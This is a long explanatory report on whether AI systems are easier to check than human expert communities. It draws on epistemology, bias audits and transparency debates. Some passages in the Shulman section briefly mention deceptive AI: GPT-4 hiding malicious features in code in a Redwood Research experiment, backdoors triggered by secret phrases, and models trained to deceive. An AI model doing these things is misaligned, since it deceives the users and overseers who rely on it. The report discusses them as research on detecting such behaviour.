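# Are AI systems easier to check than human expert communities?

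## What it means to check an expert or an AI system

People take most of what they believe about medicine, law, engineering and the sciences from others who know more than they do. For a long time these were human experts, and journals, universities, licensing boards and courts caught many of their mistakes. Many people now ask AI systems the same questions. Some see this as an improvement because anyone can ask an AI system one question a thousand times, and its makers can deliberately try to make it fail or examine its internal workings, which nobody can do with a human expert. Others answer that AI systems do not replace the ways human experts criticise and correct one another, and that much AI testing relies on those experts. The dispute is about checkability, which is how easily, independently and reliably people can find the errors in a source. A check is any procedure that could show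 that an answer or its source is wrong.

At a primary care clinic in Boston, 98 patients talked with an AI chatbot up to five days before seeing their doctor, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. The chatbot gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses. Its top suggestion matched the diagnosis doctors later confirmed in more than half of the cases, and one of its top three did in 75%. It made something up in one conversation. Doctors watched every conversation as it happened, and Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, warned that the results therefore can't show how safe the chatbot would be without supervision.

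A patient in that position might get conflicting diagnoses from her doctor and a chatbot for a cough that won't go away. She can ask the doctor for reasons, look up the doctor's licence, or see a second doctor. She can also ask the chatbot for reasons, and then do things no doctor would tolerate: ask again in a new conversation, reword her symptoms twenty ways, or add a fever and see whether the diagnosis changes. A chest scan would test both answers equally well, but she would need a radiologist to read it for her.

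Researchers face the same difficulty. To score a chatbot, they need a reference answer, which is one they accept as correct and grade other answers against. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports a trial of this kind with a chatbot called AMIE. An internist reviewed the patients' charts and noted whether each final diagnosis came from a laboratory test or scan, from a specialist, or only from the judgement of the patient's own doctor. The researchers rightly call a diagnosis that rests only on the doctor's judgement a less robust standard. A chatbot marked wrong by that standard may only have disagreed with the doctor.

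### Epistemic dependence

Philosophers call the patient's situation epistemic dependence, which means believing something on another's word without being able to assess the reasons for it. In the classic account, *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) imagines a layperson, B, and an expert, A. B has not gathered the evidence, is not competent to gather it, cannot judge the evidence A collected, and may not even understand it. B can still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, but B's reasons are about A and add nothing to the evidence about the cough.

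A layperson can check a doctor only up to a point. They might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but to confirm a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent, they would generally have to know what doctors know. They can ask other physicians, but Hardwig says that relying on their word extends and refines the layperson's dependence on experts without ending it. He concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts, and that someone who insisted on independent judgement about everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He expects many philosophers to dislike this conclusion.

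Experts stand in the same relation to one another. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the groups that analysed it measured some 300,000 events to isolate 47. Many of the authors could not say how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article. According to Hardwig, either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the community knows it, and no single member does.

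Hardwig also points out that laypeople have to worry more than fellow experts about whether an expert is biased or lying. Fellow experts can test the arguments for themselves, and colleagues who argue in bad faith "will be found out". A layperson's protection therefore depends on how well experts catch one another.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend Hardwig's point to AI systems, which increasingly consult other AI systems on a user's behalf. The chain of dependence then includes links that no person has examined. Marchal and colleagues want trust in such systems to rest on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence and openness to refutation.

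### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought Hardwig had left the layperson with too little to go on. He asked what evidence a novice could use when two experts disagree, and listed five kinds: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by other experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, but all five kinds also apply to AI systems, some much better than others.

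Experts' arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice can still observe how the experts debate. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other never manages to, Goldman takes that as a fallible sign of greater expertise, but he warns that quickness and polish mislead. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. The sign is even weaker with a chatbot, which produces a fluent reply to nearly any objection, whether the reply is right or wrong. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that AI systems show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that can reveal a shaky human expert. That claim is too strong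 for systems such as AMIE, which attaches a probability to each diagnosis, but a stated probability helps only if someone has compared such figures with what turned out to be true.

Agreement needs more care, and Goldman gives it a little mathematics. A guru's devoted followers all believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient has asthma, and suppose that doctors X and Y both believe it. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, Y's agreement strengthens the case for H only if

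P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having asthma, and each doctor diagnoses it in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who do not. One diagnosis raises the probability that the patient has asthma to 80%. A second diagnosis, reached independently, raises it to 94%. If the second doctor merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%, no matter how many more doctors do the same.

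If a chatbot's error is systematic, meaning that it recurs in every case of the same kind, asking the chatbot again is much like asking a guru's follower to check the guru. A different company's model is a better second opinion, though how much better is hard to say. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that language models assessing papers on microbes and cancer agreed with one another more than human experts did. The difference came entirely from long written answers; agreement was about the same on multiple-choice and rating questions. The experts wrote concisely, so the models' answers had more room to overlap. Similar training data may also have contributed. Neither explanation is a reason to think the models were right.

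Goldman treats credentials as a record of past agreement, because the certifiers were satisfied that the trainee had mastered the methods and facts they themselves accept. The nearest equivalents for AI are scores on standard sets of questions, approval by regulators, and audits, which are structured examinations by people who did not build the system. These are weaker evidence of untested abilities than a medical degree is. Someone who passes a hard cardiology exam can almost certainly take a pulse, but Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, cite evidence that AI models can do impressively on one task and fail unexpectedly on a closely related one.

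As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI systems may do better here because they work without social or economic pressures. That may be true of the program, but the company that trains and sells it is under such pressures, and its customers have little means of seeing how its interests shaped the answers. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because anyone a layperson might ask for a second opinion shares it. A model trained on the field's publications may well share it too.

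A source's track record, meaning how often its past answers turned out to be true, may be a novice's best evidence. But judging those answers seems to require the expertise the novice lacks. Goldman's solution is that statements only experts can judge ("esoteric" statements) can become ones anyone can check ("exoteric" statements) with time. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Similarly, most drivers cannot judge a mechanic's advice until they see whether the car starts. Goldman admits that track records are often unavailable. A juror cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right, and most patients cannot do so for their doctor.

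The case for AI looks strongest on track records, because a tester can run a model through thousands of old cases with known outcomes. But the record covers only the kind of question the tester asked. A question outside the system's validated domain is the first of Lange's conditions for withholding deference. The others are evidence of recurring errors, disagreement from a comparably reliable authority, and information that the system probably did not take into account. Some answers also never become exoteric. *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that doctors are still better than chatbots at weighing treatment options. That judgement is hard to score because nobody observes how the same patient would have fared on the other treatment.

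Levy doubts that Goldman's criteria work as Goldman intends. People do use them, Levy argues, but only to extend trust they already have to new people and claims. Counting citations won't persuade someone who already distrusts climate scientists. To use agreement as a criterion, a layperson would need to tell a sound consensus from groupthink, which requires knowing how much the members of a field ought to rely on one another. Experts in every field rely on one another a great deal, and even a biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust. The proper amount of reliance differs from field to field, and judging it takes training in the field.

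Levy's argument about human experts applies equally to a chatbot's published test score, which means something only to a reader who trusts the people who wrote and graded the test. AI systems might therefore have an advantage in checks whose results a layperson can understand without trusting anyone new. For example, if a chatbot gives two incompatible answers to the same medical question, a reader without medical training can tell that at least one is wrong.

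### Answers, sources and understanding

Checking an answer means testing the claim itself, as a biopsy does. Checking a source means finding out how far to trust the person or system that made the claim, for example from a licence or a test score. Neither check replaces the other. If a source is right 95 times in 100, we still don't know which five answers are wrong. A biopsy settles only one case, so the doctor's next diagnosis is as uncertain as before.

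Karnatak and colleagues think that developers and researchers focus too much on the average. They ask instead whether a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. To have such grounds, they argue, the user must be able to see which evidence supports which claim, find out how the system selected that evidence, and contest the result. A list of citations is not enough, because a cited article may be real and still not support the sentence the chatbot cites it for.

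A person can check that an answer is right without understanding why it is right. A patient whose biopsy comes back positive has a well-checked diagnosis but may have no idea how the disease works. Most people who rely on experts get along without such understanding. A source is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot follow its steps from question to answer. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that nearly all expert reasoning is opaque. A patient would need something like a doctor's training to follow the doctor's reasoning in full. Ross concludes that opacity alone is no reason to refuse an AI system's answers. People want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, which they may be able to establish in other ways.

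The comparison holds for the patient but is weaker for specialists. Another cardiologist can follow most of what the first one says, and object to it. Ross acknowledges that with the most powerful AI models, nobody, including the engineers, may understand what each piece of data contributed to the output. Still, engineers can record things about a model that nobody can record about a doctor. AMIE produced a provisional list of diagnoses between turns of the conversation. The researchers extracted each list with its probabilities and had a second AI model grade them against the final diagnosis. They could see when the right answer appeared, but not why.

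### One expert, a community, and a model with many copies

A doctor's opinion should be compared with a chatbot's reply, and an expert community with an AI model plus everyone who tests and repairs it. An expert community here means the people trained in a field and the institutions through which they criticise, certify and correct one another. It is easy to mix these levels, which can make a lone doctor look badly checked beside a model that outsiders have tested on thousands of cases, or a single chatbot reply look flimsy beside the whole of medicine.

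Expert communities check themselves in several ways. In peer review, journal editors send a manuscript to other specialists before publishing it. Doctors ask colleagues for second opinions. Licensing boards examine newcomers and can strike off practitioners, so experts have to answer for what they claim. Researchers also have a reason to check their rivals' results, since they can make a name by showing that one is wrong. These checks are patchy. Hardwig observes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy.

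The AI systems in this report are mostly language models. A language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to give useful answers. Training sets the model's weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers that store what the model has retained. The prompt is the text the model receives, which includes the user's question and often company instructions that the user never sees. The model uses the prompt and its weights to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. As a result, the same prompt can produce different answers. Human experts' answers also vary, both between experts and from one day to the next.

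Companies also release new versions, with new weights or new hidden instructions, sometimes under the old name. A test result applies only to the version tested. Many copies of one version can run at once with identical weights, so a million patients may in effect be consulting the same doctor. A systematic error in a model therefore reaches everyone who asks the relevant question, not just one doctor's patients, though the company can also correct it for all of them at once.

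### How checks differ

The value of a check depends on how much time and money it takes, how independent it is of the source, who may carry it out, and which errors it can catch. A check is less independent if it could go wrong for the same reasons as the answer. For example, asking a second doctor from the same medical school is a less independent check than a blood test. Who may carry out a check is a legal question as well as a technical one, since anyone can put questions to a public chatbot, but the company behind it decides who may examine its weights.

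| Check | Cost | Independence | Who can do it | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the doctor or chatbot for reasons | Minutes | Low: the source supplies the reasons | Anyone, though few can judge the reply | Contradictions and obvious gaps |
| Asking the chatbot again in a fresh conversation | Seconds | Low: the weights are the same | Anyone | Answers that vary at random |
| Seeing a second doctor | A fee and a wait | Moderate: doctors share training and textbooks | Another doctor | Slips and habits peculiar to the first doctor |
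| Scoring a chatbot on old cases | High to set up, low to repeat | Depends on where the reference answers come from | Testers with access to case records | Systematic errors on the kinds of case in the set |
| Biopsy or scan | High for each patient | High | Specialists | A wrong diagnosis from either source, within the limits of the test |

The easiest checks in the table are also the least independent, and repeating them does not make up for that. If the chatbot makes the same error about a patient's cough in every conversation, she could ask it in a million new conversations without finding the error, unless she had an answer from another source to compare.

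## The case that AI systems are easier to check

Repeating a question won't expose an error that a chatbot makes every time, but changing the question might. In *Algorithms can be more accountable than people*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten asks how anyone could find out whether a hypothetical process for awarding a benefit is biased against a particular group. An official who makes the decisions can lie about them or sincerely but wrongly believe they were fair. If a program makes them, a tester can check whether it received any information about group membership, run it again with only that field changed, or compare its results for the group with everyone else's.

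Felten wrote the post after hearing social scientists treat it as obvious that algorithms make decisions less accountable. He thinks the problem is usually secrecy rather than computation. A company may choose to withhold its program or data from outsiders, sometimes for good legal reasons, but an official who doesn't explain a decision is just as opaque.

A reader commenting on the post raised a harder problem. A program that learns from data may infer a person's group membership from other details even if it never receives that information, and belonging to the group might lower the chance of getting the benefit by as little as 1%. Changing one field would not reveal this, so a tester would have to compare the groups statistically. If about half of all applicants succeed, the tester needs roughly 39,000 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of one percentage point.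 Few officials make that many decisions in a career, but a program can make them in an afternoon once someone has supplied 78,000 realistic applications.

### The argument in full

Felten's point is part of a larger argument, set out below, to which economists, lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers have all contributed.

1. Anyone with access to an AI system can give it the same case again with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes. Human experts can't reliably tell us what they would have decided in the altered case.
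2. The people who build an AI system have to specify what it should predict and from which data, so an auditor can trace an error to one of those choices. Human experts keep no such record of how they judge.
3. Experts' explanations do not make up for this, because people often don't know why they decided as they did. Opacity is therefore no special handicap of AI.
4. Once someone finds an error in an AI system, its makers can correct it for every user. Changing the habits of thousands of experts is slow and often fails.
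5. Rival parties can each build and test their own systems, and if these agree, nobody is likely to have rigged the answer.
6. Human experts share training, loyalties and blind spots, so they often fail to catch one another's errors.
7. Therefore, provided that auditors get the access they need, people can find errors in AI systems more cheaply, independently and reliably than errors in human experts.

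A program can by its nature be rerun, as long as someone has kept a copy. Nearly all the other claims on the list are empirical. Psychologists can test how well people know their own reasons, and auditors can compare how much work it takes to find and fix errors in programs and in people. The claim about rival parties is largely a prediction about systems no one has built yet. Whether the proviso about access is met depends on law and company policy, and a critic could fairly say that much of the case depends on that proviso.

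### Two studies of racial bias

The best-known evidence comes from *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019), in which an economist compares two of his own studies, one that audited people and one that audited a program.

In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported the first of these experiments in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They took résumés that real job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online, changed the details, and used each one in the other city. To find names that employers would read as Black or white, they drew candidates from Massachusetts birth certificates and tried each name on 30 people in public places in Chicago. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not take to be Black. Then they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, clerical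 and customer-service jobs. Most employers got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, and in each pair the researchers randomly gave one applicant a Black-sounding name.

Researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés, so only the names could explain a difference in callbacks. Résumés with white-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got one for about every 15. A white-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. Better qualifications didn't close the gap, because they brought nearly 30% more callbacks for résumés with white-sounding names but a smaller increase for those with Black-sounding names.

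Mullainathan compares the work to a covert operation. The team collected ads every day, faxed résumés, set up phone lines with voicemail, and waited months for its first data. Even then, its finding was only about employers on average. Four résumés can't show whether a particular firm discriminates, because a firm might call one white applicant and no Black ones by chance.

The second study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which Mullainathan wrote with Ziad Obermeyer and two others, examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The help was for people with several chronic illnesses and might include a direct phone line to someone who knew their case. The program gave each patient a risk score, and those above a threshold were accepted automatically. Mullainathan estimates that the program had affected roughly a hundred million people.

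Mullainathan (2019) explains in the lecture *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* how the team found the bias. Using data on about 200,000 patients, the team plotted how ill Black and white patients with the same score were in the following year. The Black patients were sicker on nearly every measure, and at the threshold for automatic enrolment they had over a quarter more chronic illnesses. When the team plotted medical costs instead of illness, the gap vanished. The makers had built the program to predict costs, and it did so equally well for both groups. But American society spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so a program that uses cost as a measure of illness rates Black patients as healthier than they are. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

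The team wrote to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had about 48,000 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then developed a revised program that cut this excess by 84%, to under 8,000. Hiring managers can't be updated this way, and Mullainathan notes that training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best.

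The contrast is real, but the two studies are not closely comparable. One involved hundreds of employers who had no reason to cooperate, while the other involved a single program and a database. An auditor with one large employer's complete hiring records would have had a much easier time than a team working by fax. Mullainathan says that researchers very rarely get to study such a program from the inside. This one had already been scoring patients on a vast scale before researchers examined it, so an error that is easy to find can still go unnoticed for a long time.

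To find the bias, the team needed a second measure of how ill the patients were. They took it from medical records, so they were checking the program against what doctors and laboratories had already established. Changing a patient's recorded race, as Felten's example suggests, can miss this kind of error, because past spending reflects the disparity even if the program never receives anyone's race.

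The study is now seven years old and examined a scoring program far simpler than a chatbot. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the researchers limited their findings to one algorithm at one academic medical centre. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that Congress asked a federal agency in 2020 for a broader review of the use of race and ethnicity in health-care algorithms.

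The test also now needs less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity that compares possible targets for prediction, such as total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions, and identifies the least biased. It needed data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available. But *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that researchers have no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing whether health models already in use are biased.

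*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of "unjustified" disparities that applies to both people and programs. It flags decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the decision-maker intended and whether or not group membership was an explicit factor. So where good records exist, an auditor can apply the same statistics to human decisions as to a program's, but still can't rerun the people as they could the program.

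### Choices that builders must write down

Mullainathan's team traced the health-care bias to one decision, the choice to predict costs. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think that auditors could do the same with most programs that screen people for jobs, loans or bail. They distinguish two programs that people often confuse. The "screener" gives each applicant a score, and the "trainer" produces the screener from past cases. To build a trainer, someone must choose which past cases to include, which outcome to predict, and which facts about the applicants the program may use. After that, statistics mostly determine the weight each fact receives.

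A human recruiter for a police department can look for "good" officers without defining the word. Someone building a hiring program has to decide whether it means making many arrests or getting on well with the neighbourhood, and that choice will shape the force. If the program then turns down more women than men, an auditor can change the outcome it predicts, the past cases it learns from or the facts it may use, retrain it, and measure how much of the gap disappears. What remains may come from differences that arose before anyone applied. There is often too little data to check human recruiters. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that has hired 10 people in five years for a job with 20 plausibly relevant qualifications, so few that no statistical method could show whether it passed over someone just as good.

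Kleinberg and colleagues base their case on experiments and records, which don't require an auditor to understand the program by reading it. They call that mathematically impossible, because the only way to learn what a program will do is to run it.

Mullainathan and his colleagues ran such an experiment on bail decisions. They trained a program on New York cases to predict which defendants would commit crimes if released before trial. Judges released 74% of defendants. The team estimated that the program could have released just as many with about a quarter less crime, though it would have detained slightly more minority defendants than the judges did. When the researchers required equal release rates for all races, nearly all of the reduction in crime remained. These estimates rest on statistical assumptions because the researchers could not observe what the jailed defendants would have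 done if released. Still, they could give the program a different aim and use the same data to estimate how the change would affect crime, which no one can do with judges.

A written rule can also be rigged. Another reader of Felten's post recalls an aunt, a biology professor, who handed over her students' test and homework scores and asked for weights that would give certain students certain grades. Anyone could have inspected the resulting formula without learning that she had chosen the grades first. This is why Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies keep their training data and every component of the program for inspection. Mullainathan also calls for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and wrote in 2019 that proper regulation did not yet exist. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it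 is among people.

Felten's test carries over to chatbots much better than the argument from specification does. The builders of a language model also write down an objective, but "predict the next word, then give answers that raters like" explains very little about why the model suggested asthma. Kleinberg and colleagues designed their framework for cases in which the trainer, the screener and the data are all fixed and stored, and they exempt systems that retrain constantly. Few auditors could afford to retrain a large language model with one choice changed, even if its maker gave them the data, but they can easily apply Felten's test by changing one word of a prompt.

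### A double standard for opacity

Many proposals for regulating AI would require systems to explain their decisions. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect a double standard, which may come from overestimating how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by citing the offence and the defendant's record, and is not expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour, in terms of what someone believes and wants, the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues argue that similar explanations should be enough for a program. Requiring an account of its internal architecture would hold it to a stricter standard than courts apply to judges, and the account might not help anyone.

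*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overrate their understanding of human decision-makers. In each of three experiments, about 400 people recruited online considered either a human or an algorithm doing the same job: judging whether a defendant would reoffend, assessing video interviews, or diagnosing disease from MRI scans. Half immediately rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how the decision-maker worked. The other half had to explain in detail how it worked before giving their rating.

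| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm in the judge's place | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm in the recruiter's place | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm in the radiologist's place | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People were at first much more confident that they understood the humans than the algorithms, but their confidence about the humans also fell further when they had to explain what they knew. Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume the judge or radiologist does it the same way. Two further experiments support this. In one, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it very hard to predict reoffending, and told others that it is easy. Those told it was hard became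 less confident in their own judgement, and their ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by only 0.48 points after they tried to explain, compared with 1.38 in the other group. In the second experiment, participants who first listed how they differed from a radiologist overestimated their understanding of the radiologist much less. Neither change significantly affected how much participants overestimated their understanding of the algorithm.

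These results undercut a common intuition, but they come from laypeople rating their own sense of understanding. They don't measure how well one radiologist can follow another's reading of a scan. Even if the public understands both kinds of decision-maker equally badly, the argument still needs its other premises to show that the algorithm is easier to check.

Ross thinks the debate has wrongly compared opaque AI with ordinary people instead of experts. We expect an ordinary person who makes an important decision about us to give reasons that most people can follow, but we don't expect this of a structural engineer. Ross would accept opaque AI on roughly the terms on which Hardwig's layperson accepts an expert. An opaque system would be acceptable only if no people or transparent programs already do the task on the same scale, no transparent program could do it, and nobody can explain the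 opaque system in the time available. Ross admits that these conditions would rule out many systems already in use.

People also trust engineers because professional bodies certify them, and because many engineers who trained separately reach the same conclusions. For AI, Ross suggests building several models with different designs and training data and seeing whether they agree, but was unsure whether enough sufficiently different models existed. Institutions that certify AI have also had much less time to prove themselves than those that certify human experts.

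### Rival models and a billion claims

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of advanced AI, takes the idea of agreement between models much further. In a 2024 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he described how AI might settle factual disputes that now divide people along party lines.

Developers would first train a model to predict accurately, scoring it on what happens and not on whether people like its answers. If a model's training data stop in 2021, for instance, developers can have it make predictions about 2022 and grade them immediately. Researchers would then use interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computations, to find out what the model treats as true when it predicts. Shulman thinks a model needs accurate beliefs to predict well, whereas people often have reasons to believe whatever suits their side.

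Next, computer scientists from rival groups, such as the left and the right or hostile countries, would each separately train a model or take an existing one and apply the same methods. Shulman expects their models to give the same answers, much as geologists of every religion agree about plate tectonics. A voter who can't follow the technical work could still see that opponents with strong reasons to disagree had got the same result.

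Once the procedure is cheap to run, a watchdog organisation could use it on a billion claims. A newspaper that now reports one party's claim and the other's denial could add the truth-tracking models' output. Anyone who misreported that output would be easy to catch, because others could run the models and show the result. Shulman compares such a lie to an arithmetic error in a published article.

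Many disputed questions have no outcome to grade an answer against. Shulman proposes testing rules of reasoning for these questions, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether the same evidence would still persuade if it favoured the other party. Researchers would measure which rules make models more accurate on questions with known answers. They would keep the set of rules small and simple so that nobody could write the desired conclusions into it. Then they would train a model to deceive while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until the deception failed. They would then apply the surviving rules to harder questions.

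Shulman offers some evidence that rules can do this. Some scientific journals now accept studies based on their plans, before any results exist, and he says the findings hold up about as well as they should when others repeat the studies. For AI, he cites an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which various procedures only partly succeeded in stopping GPT-4 from hiding malicious features in code.

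If the left and the right train their models on much the same text, agreement between the models shows that neither side rigged the answer, but both models may have picked up the same mistake. Predictive training is supposed to correct such mistakes, and it can where there are many events to learn from. But Shulman himself points out that the world economy has only one history. A model that learns from the 2008 recession has also learned a good deal about unemployment in the years that followed, so the two don't work well as independent tests. To test harder reasoning, he suggests giving a model only what people knew in 1900 and seeing whether it anticipates quantum mechanics. Success would be impressive, but we could recognize it only because physicists later found the answer. Shulman would also extend the method to moral philosophy, where there are no established answers to check a model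 against.

Shulman says much work remains before anyone should rely on such advice. If someone asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI, and it recommends rules that suit OpenAI, they have good reason to doubt the answer. Most voters couldn't check a model even if they had its weights, so each political faction needs people it trusts among those who build or audit the models. Technical experts also need better ways to find backdoors, which are hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour when a secret phrase appears. Shulman compares the difficulty to that of a foreign government that buys Microsoft Windows and can't hope to find every flaw in it. He also wants outside organisations to develop measures of honesty and apply them to the large companies' models. He thinks small academic groups could do this well because they have the independence that the companies lack.

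Checking is hardest early on, when one company or country is well ahead and won't let others inspect its best model. Shulman hopes that people could then use a weaker model they trust to cross-examine the stronger one, since following a proof is often easier than finding one.

### Experts who share their training

The case also rests on the premise that human experts share blind spots. Shulman describes scholars who treat some authority as beyond question and support one another in cliques, "never exposing themselves to experimental feedback from the world". His historical example is the divine right of kings, which scholars defended while monarchs paid them. He also says that perhaps half of the studies in prestigious modern science journals replicate, although all of them passed peer review.

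*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* discusses a standard formula for estimating kidney function. The formula included an adjustment that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of otherwise similar white patients, which could keep Black patients from getting a transplant. A second opinion would not have helped if both doctors used the formula.

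People who argue that AI systems are easier to check think such examples are typical. The members of a field share teachers and depend on one another for jobs and publication, so their agreement may be little better evidence than that of the guru's followers. But AI models learn from the same field's textbooks. The experts' shared background therefore supports the case for AI only if different models share fewer errors than different experts do, which researchers can measure.

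## The case that human expert communities are better checked

The argument for AI nearly always compares a program with one person, such as a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist. The main reply is that people rely on whole communities of experts. A patient who accepts a diagnosis of asthma is trusting her doctor and, through her doctor, the researchers who worked out how to recognise asthma, the reviewers who read their papers, and the rivals who hoped to prove them wrong. The criteria for diagnosing asthma are published, so thousands of other doctors can challenge them.

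*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) draws on two accounts of how a community checks claims. The sociologist Robert Merton counted "organised scepticism" among the norms that constitute science, meaning that scientists should question a claim before they accept it. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that objectivity comes from critical exchange among diverse inquirers, so even a very careful scientist can't achieve it alone.

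Diversity matters because people rarely notice their own assumptions. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) cites Longino's point that no researcher can be aware of all the background assumptions behind their work. A lung specialist who treats only adults may assume that asthma looks the same in children, and a children's doctor might spot the mistake at once. By this standard, a field whose members all trained in the same way is poorly checked, however fiercely they argue, and could easily miss an error like the one in the kidney formula.

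Scientists also document their work so that others can check it. Koskinen quotes another philosopher, Sanford Goldberg, on the "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". Rivals in that network have their own reasons to look for mistakes. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks that judicial norms and other social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. If Maclure is right, we can't infer much about how well appeals and published rulings expose a judge's errors from experiments showing that people can't explain how a judge thinks.

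Real communities may fall short of this. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) describes crises in peer review capacity and in replication. Lee adds that scientists have a history of taking signs of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they don't suit, and fears that AI tools for judging research will be especially prone to this.

A supporter of AI can also point out that models have testers and auditors, and that an outsider can build a reputation by finding an embarrassing fault in a model, just as a scientist can by finding one in a colleague's work. The case for expert communities therefore needs some difference between criticising a colleague and testing a program, since both experts and models have critics. Philosophers have proposed several such differences.

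### When a program needs a different explanation

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli and colleagues) argues that people should accept the same kind of reasons from a program as they accept from a judge. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) describes two situations in which such reasons are not enough.

Describing a system in terms of beliefs and wants can leave out important facts, for example when the system malfunctions. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed 189 people. The plane had an automatic system that adjusted its angle in flight and depended heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to lower the nose leaves out the fact investigators most need,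 which is that the designers had let one faulty sensor bring down the plane.

Günther and Kasirzadeh build on this case to argue more generally that people should, by default, demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical. Engineers can usually describe an algorithm's design more fully than neuroscientists can describe a brain, and can change it more easily, so people have more control over what algorithms do and more responsibility for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that some human behaviour also calls for an explanation in terms of how the brain works. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, for example, we explain the shouting by the disorder and not by a wish to insult people. But nobody can yet explain most human decisions this way.

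Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument helps the case for AI at least as much as it hurts that case. They hold algorithms to a higher standard because investigators can take them apart and engineers can fix them. An aircraft maker can add a second sensor to every plane, but there is no similar repair for a bad habit among pilots.

Their other situation is harder for the case for AI. They imagine a neural network, a program that learns its own patterns from examples, which sorts pictures with dogs from pictures without. It takes in 1,200 values for the colours of pixels and combines them into features such as

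x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅.

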